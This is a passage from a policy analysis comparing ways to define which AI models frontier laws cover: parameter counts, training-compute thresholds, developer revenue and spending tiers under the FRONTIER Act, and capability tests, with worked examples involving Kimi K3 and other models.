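Parameter count is the easiest measure to verify for an open model. Fortune reported 2.7 trillion parameters for K3 and Moonshot AI lists 2.8 trillion, but anyone with the model file can count them. However, parameter count is a poor measure of risk. A threshold of one trillion would cover Alibaba's largest Qwen model but not the much smaller Flash-Next, which scores slightly higher. A developer could also get under a threshold of 20 billion by building a model with 19 billion parameters instead of 21 billion, which would hardly affect what it can do.

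### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute to define models. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know in advance roughly how many operations they will need. A cloud provider can check the total from its own records without seeing the model or the data. Compute is also hard to manipulate because, with a given design and training method, using less of it produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without giving up much capability.

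A high threshold also exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming what they call a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also counts the automatic exemption of smaller developers as an advantage.

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error on the training task. Lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only to choose which models get a closer look and to impose a few precautions that they can later lift. The developer's other obligations would depend on tests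 of the model itself. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes how existing rules use thresholds. The 2023 order and the EU's AI Act mostly use compute as a first filter to trigger reporting and testing.

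That answer works for models that a threshold catches by mistake, since testing can clear them, but not for models it misses, because nobody is required to test those. The disagreement is therefore about how many dangerous models fall below the threshold. This is a serious concern for open models, because the leading ones are probably all below it.

### What the operation count misses

Better training methods let developers get the same result from fewer operations. The figures in *Kimi K2* imply, by the 6ND formula, that Moonshot AI trained that model with about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. A year later, Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3. If that gain held at larger scales, a result that would have taken 10^26 operations with K2's methods would take 4 × 10^25 with K3's, which is about what Meta used for Llama. Two developers could then have equally risky models, with one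 above the threshold and the other well below it.

Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold, but they regard these gains as natural progress and expect the change to be gradual. A factor of 2.5 in a year is fairly fast for a threshold that a legislature has to amend, although the figure comes from one company and may not be typical.

Training after the main run is a second source of error. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By those estimates, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. The fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run, and rarely more than 14%.

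Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend counting only the main training run, because the research linking compute to performance is about that run, later training added little to the total, and measuring every fine-tuned version would be a huge burden. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all count a developer's later training too. The legislators' choice suits the newer models better, since a count of the main run alone would miss all the extra training behind DeepSeek R1 and K3.1 Pro. The burden is also smaller than Heim and Koessler feared, because the state laws don't make a downstream company add the original developer's compute to its own.

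Compute is harder to count when a model is distilled. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that distillation lets a developer approach a stronger model's abilities with much less compute, possibly staying below the threshold. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, some of the compute behind K3's abilities was used in Anthropic's training run and isn't included in K3's total. The 2025 export rule tried to count such compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still considers compute a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to categorise models.

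A user can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each one, either by letting the model reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might let a model below a training threshold match models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". The paper also notes that returns can level off, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much compute might waste most of it unless researchers had found ways to use it.

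The same paper discusses counting the computing used to run a model toward the legal total, but a model's status would then depend on what each user does with it. A company that hosts its model can measure and cap that use, but the developer of an open model can do neither, and doesn't know when it publishes the weights how much computing an attacker will have.

Open developers have relied heavily on these techniques. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open models have improved quickly over the past two years through reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use, but that their pre-training has barely grown. Most still had around a trillion parameters. Moonshot built K3 partly to change that. It created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual machines where the model can attempt tasks, for K3's reinforcement learning and evaluation. That suggests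 a lot of training after pre-training, but the sandbox count doesn't show outsiders how many operations the training used.

### Whether to lower the threshold to 10^25

One response is to lower the threshold. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. On compute alone, that would cover Llama and exclude gpt-oss-120b and Olmo. K3 would be a close call at the low end of its compute range, where the main run took 9.7 × 10^24 operations and a modest amount of reinforcement learning would have put the total over the threshold.

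David Sacks objects that the draft would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he added that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but that figure comes from the political argument, not from measurement.

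Sacks has a point about cost, because many start-ups can afford a $7 million training run and the price keeps falling. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

Both thresholds will cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will have passed each one by the end of 2028:

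| Threshold | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

It also expects the yearly increase to grow, which could strain both regulators and developers. By these medians, lowering the threshold tenfold would about double the number of models covered in 2028. That may be reasonable in order to include the strongest open models, if the duties are light.

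The two federal proposals roughly fit Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb that stricter requirements should go with a higher threshold. Anthropic's draft has the lower threshold, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises it for letting outside evaluators certify themselves and for making it very hard to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, which has the higher threshold, would license its evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on preemption.

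The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would have to review the threshold at least every two years and account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler see those advances as a reason to consider a lower threshold, because they let developers build more capable models with less compute. If officials concluded that 10^26 had become too high to cover dangerous models, they would have to ask Congress to lower it.

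### Regulating developers instead of models

Another group of proposals would stop classifying models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier laws should apply to large AI developers, whatever models they make and however people use them. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. Such a rule avoids most of the problems with counting training operations, because a company can't escape it by distilling a model or training it more efficiently.

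The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way. A company must first have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Its finances over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates, then determine how much it has to do:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
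| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Licensed evaluators would also assess whether very large developers were doing enough about catastrophic risk.

The June draft, by contrast, excluded any company with less than $50 million in annual revenue. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described that minimum as a departure from the state laws. The bill drops it for the lowest tier, and the spending test covers some companies that the states treat as small. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on training and earned $60 million over three years would be large under the bill, but not in California or New York, where a large developer must have more than $500 million in revenue in a single year.

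Identical models can still fall under different rules because of their developers' finances. If the start-up had earned $45 million instead, with the same model and spending, it would have only the basic duties. If a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue then bought the start-up, the same weights would belong to a large developer in all three jurisdictions, provided the group had also spent enough on AI to meet the federal test.

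A purely financial rule would reverse some of the results for the test models. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably all be covered, and so would gpt-oss-120b, despite its modest compute. The Allen Institute would probably be exempt. Whether Moonshot would be covered is less clear, partly because American officials would struggle to check a Chinese company's accounts. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks, however, apply only to a developer's frontier models, so gpt-oss-120b is excluded regardless of how much OpenAI earns.

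Regulating developers works best while the developer still controls the model. It is much less effective against a small company that strips the safeguards from someone else's published weights, because that company may have little revenue or spending. Revenue and spending are a better guide to what a company can afford to do about safety than to what its model can do.

### Tests and comparisons with open models

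A capability test comes closest to measuring what legislators care about. Heim and Koessler agree that it is a better guide to risk than compute, but would not use it as a first filter because it comes too late and costs too much to run on every model. An open model also has to be tested before release for the test to affect the decision to publish.

The result depends on how the testers work. Suppose a rule covered any model that could complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, so it would probably not be covered if testers allowed one attempt, but might well be if they allowed ten. Giving the model extra tools or removing its safeguards first could also change the outcome. A usable law would have to settle these details, and developers would need to know them.

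ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

The most direct way to write marginal risk into a rule is to compare a model with the best open model. But the developer of a closed model can't plan around such a threshold, because a rival's release may move it at any time.

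The threshold can also move when nothing has changed in practice. Suppose someone leaks the weights of a closed model that is stronger than any open one and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Under the 2025 export rule, the weights might not count as "published" because the developer had not authorised their distribution, in which case the threshold for other closed models would stay at 10^26. If the developer authorised free distribution a month later, the threshold could rise to 3 × 10^26 that day, even though the people who wanted the weights already had them.
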